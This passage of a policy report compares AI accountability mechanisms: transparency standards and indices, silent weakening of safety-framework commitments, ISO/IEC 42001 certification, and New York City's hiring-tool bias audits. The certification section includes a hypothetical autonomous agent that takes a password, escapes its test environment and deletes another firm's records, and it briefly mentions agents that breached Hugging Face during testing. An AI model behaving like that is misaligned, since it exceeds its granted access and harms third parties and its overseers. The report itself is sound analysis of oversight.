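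Investigator level 3 calls for a log that follows a published standard. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted such a standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It has fields for a user's text, the robot's reply, and the robot's decision with a reason. A chat company could use all of these fields, but they are optional. The only required fields in a record of the robot's operation are the robot's clock time and a checksum, a short code that reveals whether the data has become corrupted. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. This may be acceptable for investigating why a robot knocked someone over, but it would be poorly suited to investigating emotional dependence that had grown over a year.

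Winfield and colleagues concede that several of the higher levels need techniques that did not exist in usable form in 2021, and that neural networks are an especially difficult case. They still think such systems are worth assessing, because a low score exposes the gap.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

IEEE 7001 applies to a system, whereas the Index applies to a company and its flagship model. The founding paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), states that the Index aims to encourage developers to share more and that its questions will change as the technology changes. The third edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

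The Index has 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the tests the developer ran. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its usage policy. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an invented example of a good answer. A developer gets either one point or none for each indicator.

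| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New 100 |
| Source of evidence | Researchers searched public information | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In 2023, the researchers sent their scores to the companies, which could contest them before publication. From 2024, they asked companies to write the first draft of the evidence, and often discussed it with the companies' staff for months. For the six companies that submitted nothing in 2025 (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers used AI agents to help find documents, then reviewed each result themselves.

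IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

### One point lost and one point won

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the file of evidence and scores for o3 and o4-mini, shows how strict the marking is. For indicator 1, the developer must state how it acquired its training data. The notes list seven possible methods: using existing public data sets, crawling the web, using data from the company's own products, licensing data, collecting new data from humans, generating new data with models, and any other method.

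OpenAI answered with a sentence from its system card, which said that the training data included public information from the internet, information accessed through partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave this answer 0 points because the exact methods were unclear.

A reader can match most of OpenAI's sentence to the list, since users' information suggests data from OpenAI's products and the trainers suggest new human data. But "publicly available" could mean ready-made data sets, web crawling or both, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI trained on text written by other models. The invented example of a good answer is no longer than OpenAI's, yet it specifies which methods the developer used and which it did not. OpenAI's sentence barely earned ChatGPT level 1 for users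 under IEEE 7001, which accepts a general answer at that level, but it earns no points here because the Index requires a specific one.

OpenAI won the point for indicator 3, on web crawling. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained that website owners can keep it out by changing a standard file on their site or by blocking the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes. This was its only point in the first 29 indicators, which cover data and computing power. The answer for most of the others was "Not disclosed".

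Transparency scores depend heavily on the questions asked and the models rated. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, rates 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that EU law calls for. The average is 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, and two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family score 31, or 74%. In the 2025 Index, OpenAI belongs to a group of companies that average 36 out of 100. The two projects rated different models with different questions, so their results are compatible, but a company could quote whichever result it preferred.

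### Why the average rose and then fell

The rise of 21 points between 2023 and 2024 mostly reflects new disclosure, since the indicators stayed the same. Companies published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to provide, such as clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data. The change in method also helped, because a company that receives a form with 100 questions can see what it has left out.

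The fall of 17 points in 2025 is much harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators, the companies and the way they gathered evidence in the same year. One new indicator is whether a company discloses the overlap between a model's training data and the questions used to test it. No company disclosed this adequately, so they all missed that point, even those that were as open as before. Newcomers such as xAI also lowered the average.

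Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score removes the effect of the newcomers. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. But these companies also faced new questions, and neither Anthropic nor Mistral submitted a report in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a company's score partly measures how much effort it put into the exercise.

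The clearest evidence of less disclosure is specific information that a company used to publish and no longer does. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions from training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, although all three were still indicators in the index. AI21 Labs is one of the highest scorers, so the decline isn't limited to secretive companies. I would be surprised if rewording the indicators alone explained Meta's loss of 29 points, particularly as IBM scored 95 on the new ones. Someone would need to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators to find out how much of the overall fall is real.

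### What a developer may reasonably keep private

A score of 100 is probably not the right goal for every company. The indicators include the five businesses that use the model most, how the developer divides computing power among its teams, and its measures against theft of the model. Customers may not want their names published, competitors would like to know where a rival is investing, and a detailed description of security measures could help a thief. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency conflicts with security, where secrecy is often a first line of defence, and with privacy. RoboTED might reveal personal information about the child who owned it if it explained its behaviour to anyone who asked, and a full log of someone's conversations with a chatbot would reveal far more.

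The Index makes some allowance for this. A company can earn the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. It may earn the point on outside access to training data even if it withholds narrow parts of the data, if it justifies doing so. For energy use, it can explain which figures it lacks and why. OpenAI gave no such reasons for these three indicators, so it got no points on them.

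Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish some information, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from all outsiders. IEEE 7001 handles this better than the Index because it treats different audiences separately. A certifier can examine source code that the public never sees, and an investigator can read a log that it would be wrong to publish. IBM's score on the Index also suggests that most companies could publish more than they do, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing to build the most capable model.

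### Whether a disclosure is true

A company earns a point in the Index by making a sufficiently specific statement, which may still be false. Some false statements are much easier for outsiders to detect than others. A website owner who has told GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay away can check the server's records to see whether it did, and can use the published addresses to tell the real GPTBot from an impostor. But the owner would have trouble discovering whether OpenAI also used an unnamed crawler. If a developer says it trained a model on three trillion words, almost nobody outside the company can confirm it.

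Companies publish many test results in system cards, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and that only some companies allow outside evaluators to assess a model before release. Without figures on the overlap between training data and test questions, a reader can't rule out that a model did well because it had already seen the questions. A company with a high transparency score has therefore given outsiders more statements to check, but those statements may still be unchecked.

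### Whether a commitment stays in force

Safety frameworks contain commitments about future models and are supposed to last longer than system cards, which describe a model at one point in time. Developers revise these frameworks, and Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or blog post.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 texts in all. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, consequence, or what the developer will disclose. Replacing "must" with "may" would count, for example.

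Each material change then goes into one of three classes. It is announced if the developer's account shows that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, without the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. The developers had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes, and xAI had published none for the other four. This gives two rates:

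strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

Google DeepMind removed an example from one of its framework's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had given the example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024, but the new version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Anthropic's largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0, contained 86 material changes. By the strict measure, 58 of them were silent, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

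Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half when 173 new commitments are included, so the 75% figure doesn't show that the frameworks are simply shrinking. More worryingly, 70% of the weakenings were silent by the strict measure, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid anything, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added.

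The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and their maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed well on which changes were material, but their agreement on which were announced fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. Counting changed sections instead of changed commitments also lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

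Even by the lower figures, an auditor who reads only the current framework and its changelog would miss many changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which neither the EU's code nor California's law requires. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, provides most of this information. Anthropic's redline of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes. By the strict measure, the accompanying changelog and version history did not disclose two of them.

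Readers also need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of a separate compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three, so readers without saved copies cannot check the changelog. Developers in the sample also replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, and two of the replacements materially changed a commitment.

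## Certified management systems: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and certifiers can certify companies that meet them. Readers of a developer's safety framework can notice when the policy changes, but they usually can't see whether staff follow it. A certifier can look at internal records and interview staff. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), certified companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM. A certificate covers how a company manages AI within a stated scope, so its value depends heavily on what that scope includes.

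### What the standard requires

The requirements fill seven clauses, in the same order as in ISO's standards for quality and information security. The last column of the table gives examples of what an auditor might ask to see.

| Clause | What the company must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the system covers and whose needs matter | Scope statement |
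| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | Approved policy, list of roles |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, then choose controls | Risk and impact assessments |
| 7. Support | Provide competent staff, resources and documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls | The assessment for one particular release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, audit it internally and have management review it | Internal audit reports, minutes |
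| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Log of failures and corrections |

DNV, one of the large certifiers, says on its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* page that a company must complete internal audits and a management review before the certification audit.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, or measures for reducing risk. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from a company that sells AI voice agents, lists their subject areas, including the data a company uses, the life cycle of its AI systems, the assessment of impacts, and relations with suppliers and customers. A company applying the standard compares its own risks with the annex and writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. A firm that buys all its models might reasonably exclude some controls on model development, but a frontier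 developer would struggle to justify doing so.

Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two companies with different controls can therefore hold the same certificate, and a customer who has seen only the certificate can't tell which controls each company uses.

The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard requires an impact assessment but sets no maximum level of harm. If the invented chat assistant discussed earlier failed to name a helpline in one of every hundred crisis conversations, an auditor would have little basis for objecting, provided the company had assessed that risk and the right executive had accepted it under the company's criteria.

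### From the first audit to renewal

The general rules for certifying management systems come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2, when they check whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick a recent release, read its risk assessment, interview the executive who approved the release, and look for proof that the company met her conditions beforehand.

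When the auditors find that the company does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A major nonconformity, such as having no risk assessments, casts doubt on whether the management system works. The company must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction, before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, such as one missing signature among fifty, the certifier can accept a plan for correction. A company can therefore be certified even if the auditors found problems. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

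Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. Surveillance audits usually cover only part of the system. The certifier can also carry out special audits between the scheduled ones, and it can reduce a certificate's scope instead of withdrawing it, such as when a company manages one product well and another badly.

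### Rules for the certifiers

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1. The main additions concern conflicts of interest, competence and liability. Many of them appear in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to assess certifiers.

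A certifier may not sell a certification client advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Its staff may lecture in public courses, but only using generic information that anyone could get. The standard also forbids the certifier to carry out the client's internal audits, even under names such as "inspections" or "assessments". These rules are meant to stop a certifier from auditing its own advice.

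The line between assessment and advice is harder to draw just before an audit. DNV suggests that companies consider a preliminary evaluation by their certifier, to find and correct nonconformities before the official process starts. ISO/IEC 42006 treats work before the audit as free of conflict of interest when its only purpose is to determine the scope and the client's readiness. It seems acceptable for a certifier to report in a gap analysis that a company isn't ready, but explaining how to become ready would be company-specific advice.

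The client still pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to evaluate their sources of income and to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality. This requirement is a weaker safeguard than having someone else choose and pay the certifier, because a certifier known for refusing certificates may lose business to a more lenient one.

Every auditor needs skills in AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. The team must together cover the technical areas within the scope, such as language processing or fraud detection. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people to the responsible part of the management system. These skills would help an auditor investigate why a company released a harmful model, but a certifier could meet the requirements without employing anyone able to test whether an unreleased model would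 deceive its testers.

Certifiers also need insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. It covers damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. According to a note, this is not product liability, so the insurance does not guarantee the client's chatbot.

Early certificates predate all these additions. Google Cloud announced its certificate in December 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, so their first audits took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was finalized. National accreditation also took time. The UK's accreditation service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026, according to CEPA. BSI later gained American accreditation.

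### What the companies' certificates cover

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), issued it. A three-year certificate from that time would last until about the start of 2028 if the surveillance audits go well.

The announcement describes policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, as well as testing, transparency and oversight. It does not state the certificate's scope, but refers readers to the company's Trust Center for it. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and API access to its models, lists the certificate and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. The certificate might cover only commercial products, or Anthropic might just organise its help pages this way. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry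 Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry, created or renewed in October 2025, but does not give a scope either.

The table compares Anthropic's public statements with those of three other companies. "Probably" marks an inference from their wording, and the certificates may be more precise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | None in the announcement | Consumer and business AI products and models | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
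| Certifier | Schellman | Not named | Not named | Mastermind |
| Accreditation | ANAB | Not named | "Accredited", by an unnamed body | International Accreditation Service |
| Model training | Not stated | Probably | Not stated | Not stated |
| Internal use | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| Release decisions | Not stated | Probably | Probably, for the listed products | Probably, for the listed products |

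OpenAI's stated scope is the broadest. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says its management system covers its products and models "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". A producer develops AI and a provider supplies it to others, so training and release probably fall within the scope. But neither role clearly includes OpenAI's use of its own models, for instance to write code and do research. A model that OpenAI never releases might still count as one of its "models", even though it isn't a product provided to anyone.

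OpenAI's pages are also not entirely consistent about ISO/IEC 42001. The same page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge, but the text beside it says only that OpenAI "maintains" a management system, while the entry on information security and privacy mentions certifications. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which OpenAI products fall under several other standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards, but not 42001. None of this shows that OpenAI lacks a certificate, but a customer would need to see the certificate to learn who issued it and what it covers.

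Google and Microsoft list the products their certificates cover. Google Cloud's list includes the Gemini app but doesn't mention the training of models or Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Microsoft says its certificate confirms that a third party validated how the company manages the development, deployment and operation of Copilot. Developing Copilot is different from training the models it uses, some of which come from OpenAI. Microsoft's second certificate, also from Mastermind, includes Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use models from many developers.

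Outsiders can check Microsoft's claims most easily, because the company offers both the certificate and the audit report through its Service Trust Portal. Google Cloud directs readers to the International Accreditation Forum's public database of certificates. A database entry can confirm that a certificate is genuine and in force, but an audit report can also show what the auditors looked at.

For these four companies, the public descriptions do not establish that training, internal use and release are all in scope. This may matter little for a company that sells office software, but for a frontier developer it leaves out much of what people worry about, because the developer's most capable model at any time may be one that only its own staff can use.

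### A valid certificate and a serious incident

Suppose a developer has a certificate that reads: "The AI management system for the development and provision of the company's chat assistant conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, in accordance with the Statement of Applicability, version 3." Eight months after the audit, the developer tests a new model as an autonomous agent. The agent finds a password, leaves the test environment and deletes another firm's records. Can the certificate still be valid?

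It may not cover the test at all. The new model isn't part of the chat assistant yet, and the company could argue that the test was research. OpenAI's public description leaves open a similar question about the evaluation during which its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

If the test was in scope, the auditors would have asked whether the company assesses the risks of its tests and whether someone with the right authority approves them, because the certificate covers the management system. A competent engineer could have followed that process, judged an escape very unlikely, recorded her reasons, and still been wrong. The Statement of Applicability might show that the company applies a control on testing, but it wouldn't show that the barrier around this particular agent was strong enough.

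The staff might also have broken the rules without the auditors noticing, because auditors read only a sample of the records. If the company wrote 200 risk assessments that year, 5 of them skipped a required step, and the auditors read 10 at random, the probability that they saw none of the faulty ones is:

(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 77%

Good auditors would choose the riskiest projects rather than ten at random, which should improve the odds. But they couldn't have chosen this test, because it took place eight months after they left.

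The incident would not automatically invalidate the certificate. The certifier could carry out a special audit of the company's response. If the company had investigated the incident, found the cause and corrected it, the management system would have worked as the standard requires, at least after the incident. If the certifier discovered that the company had concealed the incident, it would have grounds to suspend the certificate.

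Certifiers sometimes state these limits themselves. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) for Google's quality management, which is also based on ISO/IEC 17021-1, states that a sample-based certificate gives no assurance about the organisation's performance and does not authorise the labelling of products. Certified companies are more willing to draw conclusions about their products. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, told customers that the certificate gives further assurance that Google's AI services meet industry standards for quality, safety and ethics. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* more carefully states that the certificate covers the company's AI management process for a specified scope of services.

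In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) lists the certificate among its methods of assessing risk and says that such certifications provide independent validation of its "risk frameworks". The same section opens with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers could easily conclude that Schellman had audited it. The January announcement says only that the certificate "builds on" the policy. Even if Schellman did examine the policy, it could not have used ISO/IEC 42001 to determine which dangerous capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. The standard also doesn't forbid a company from weakening its commitments, though a certifier can check whether the company followed its own procedure when it did so.

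### The case for certification

Despite these limits, certification has a practical advantage over most proposals for auditing frontier developers because it already happens. Anthropic let an accredited outside auditor examine its management system, though no law required this. The auditor worked to published requirements and could have refused the certificate. Few developers let anyone outside the company decide whether they can make a public claim about their governance.

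The process also leaves records that a company might otherwise never write. To pass, a developer needs risk assessments, a list of controls with reasons for any it omits, internal audit reports and a log of corrections. If one of its models later causes harm, an investigator could compare the risk assessment with what happened and see whether an internal auditor had warned about the problem. Auditors carrying out the kind of governance audit that Mökander and colleagues propose could start from the same documents and focus on what the certifier didn't cover, such as whether the risk judgments were sound.

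But most of these records are private, and an investigator would need the company's consent or legal powers to see them. The company might also write them mainly to satisfy the certifier. The certified companies' pages contain no evidence that certification has reduced incidents, and such evidence would be hard to gather from so few developers.

A frontier developer could make its certificate much more informative without any change to the standard. It could include training, internal use and release decisions in the scope by name, then publish the scope and the Statement of Applicability. 365agents already offers its statement to customers who need a deeper review. A developer might have to withhold details of its security controls, but it could still disclose whether internal models are covered.

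Certification doesn't replace legal compliance either. In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems. CEPA explains that once the European Commission formally recognises this standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't interchangeable with this standard, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both.

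### The NIST framework has no certificate

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its Generative AI Profile, from 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content, and suggests actions for risks such as confidently stated falsehoods. The framework is voluntary, and CEPA notes that it has no official certification comparable to ISO/IEC 42001's.

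The NIST framework consists of recommendations, so there is no fixed test for whether a developer follows it. One developer could claim to follow it after mapping every suggested action to a named employee and a record, and another after holding a workshop on its four functions. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that it shared its safety research with NIST for the framework's companion playbook, which is a useful contribution but does not show that the company applied the framework.

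An outside firm can assess a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Google Cloud reported that Coalfire, a private assessor, had examined its AI work against the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and found it "mature". A customer would need to know what Coalfire meant by "mature", which evidence it saw and what would have earned a lower rating, because another assessor could use the same word for a weaker programme.

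ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework differ less in content than in procedure. Neither sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a diligent company could learn as much from NIST's free guidance as from ISO's paid standard. With ISO/IEC 42001, however, a customer can ask for a certificate number, a scope and an expiry date, and can complain to an accreditation body if the certifier did its job badly. If a company claims to follow the NIST framework, the customer has to negotiate with that company over how to test the claim.

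## New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit of it every year and publish the results. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to mandate such audits for commercial products. Local Law 144 prescribes how to calculate bias, while ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework let each company choose how to measure a risk. It applies to companies that use the software, unlike newer state laws on frontier AI, which regulate the developers.

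### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the city's implementing rule cover tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output about a candidate, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule, this happens if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies to a résumé-scoring tool if the employer gives its score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not to the same tool if all three have equal weight.

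The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. But it does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). People in a résumé bank have not yet applied for a specific job, so the law doesn't count them as candidates.

An independent auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The department, which enforces the law, does not approve auditors, and the rule requires no particular qualifications.

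Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the results described below. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request an alternative process, although the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

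The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

An employer can comply with these requirements and still use a tool with very poor results. The department confirms in its answers that the law requires no specific action after an audit, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

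### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares this rate with that of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another move forward, the second group's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 as a minimum.

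The auditor calculates separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The combinations can show disparities that the ratio for sex alone does not. In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.98 compared with men, which is close to parity, but Black men have a ratio of 0.81 compared with white men.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two groups' shares is 1.0. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

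### What the number leaves out

A tool that selected applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1.0 in a large sample. A low ratio could come from bias in the tool, differences in experience, or a job advertisement that attracted stronger applicants from one group, and the ratio alone can't show which. The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, not for disability, age or religion.

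Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity. The rule lets an employer rely on pooled data if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool, and the employers need not be hiring for the same type of job. For example, if one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the pooled totals are 80 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women. The impact ratio for women is then 0.94, although it is 0.5 at the first employer.

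Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the city's example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify the omission and report the group's size and rate. This is statistically sensible, but Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

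### Looking for the audits

To find out how many employers were publishing, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything they might have missed.

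The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool at all, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students could also have missed a report that was hard to find on a website, or a notice that the employer sends only after someone applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that any of the others do not.

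Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant to sue, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. Although this evidence comes from auditors' impressions rather than a count of the missing audits, selective publication seems a more likely explanation for the good results than most tools being fair.

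The city has no central collection of audits, so researchers have to assemble their own, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed reports from 25 companies, two of which had since removed theirs, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

### What auditors say about the work

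For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but considered it a poor auditing mechanism. One saw it as a flawed first attempt that had to be made before better ones.

The calculation is simple, but the data for it is often hard to get. The law requires the employer to have an audit, but the vendor that built the tool may hold the records. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and confidentiality agreements made it harder to share. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data.

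Even when auditors got data, it could be unsuitable. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. The department forbids auditors to infer these characteristics, but interviewees said that some did so anyway, often from people's names. One client with no gender data assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. An auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results". The department lets employers restrict the data by period or region, and says only that the audit should explain why.

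Groves and colleagues also found disagreement about what an auditor is. Some interviewees prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, and others advised on how to fix problems or certified that someone else's audit was sound. A few thought that giving advice compromised an auditor's independence, while one said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. The rule does not settle this dispute, but it is much clearer that an employer can't audit itself. Even so, interviewees reported that some companies had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

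The law had some benefits. Several auditors said it had given clients a reason to document their systems and discuss how they used them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Its tools can no longer discriminate against applicants there, but its recruiters still might, and the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters' decisions.

### The Comptroller checks the city

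The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

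Among the same 32 companies, the department found one issue and the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. An issue is not necessarily a proven violation, but the gap is too large to be explained by one or two borderline cases. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, and these employers are the most likely to be hiding something.

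Complaints were supposed to help with this. The department told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received none, while the total is two according to the vendor's post. The number is low partly because the department's instructions require complainants to give the name and type of the tool, which a rejected applicant will rarely know if the employer never disclosed it.

The department has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has also enacted *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Better enforcement should catch more employers that plainly use a tool without an audit, but it would not by itself stop an employer from escaping the law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight.

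In Illinois, by contrast, human rights law has required notice of AI use in employment and prohibited its discriminatory use since 1 January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there can't satisfy the law by disclosing a discriminatory result.

### Language models that screen applicants

Suppose an employer asks a language model to score each résumé from 1 to 10 and interviews the highest scorers. If the score outweighs everything else, Local Law 144 appears to apply as it would to older software. The auditor's calculation uses only the applicants' groups and scores, so the auditor does not need to know how the model works. This is an advantage because a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour.

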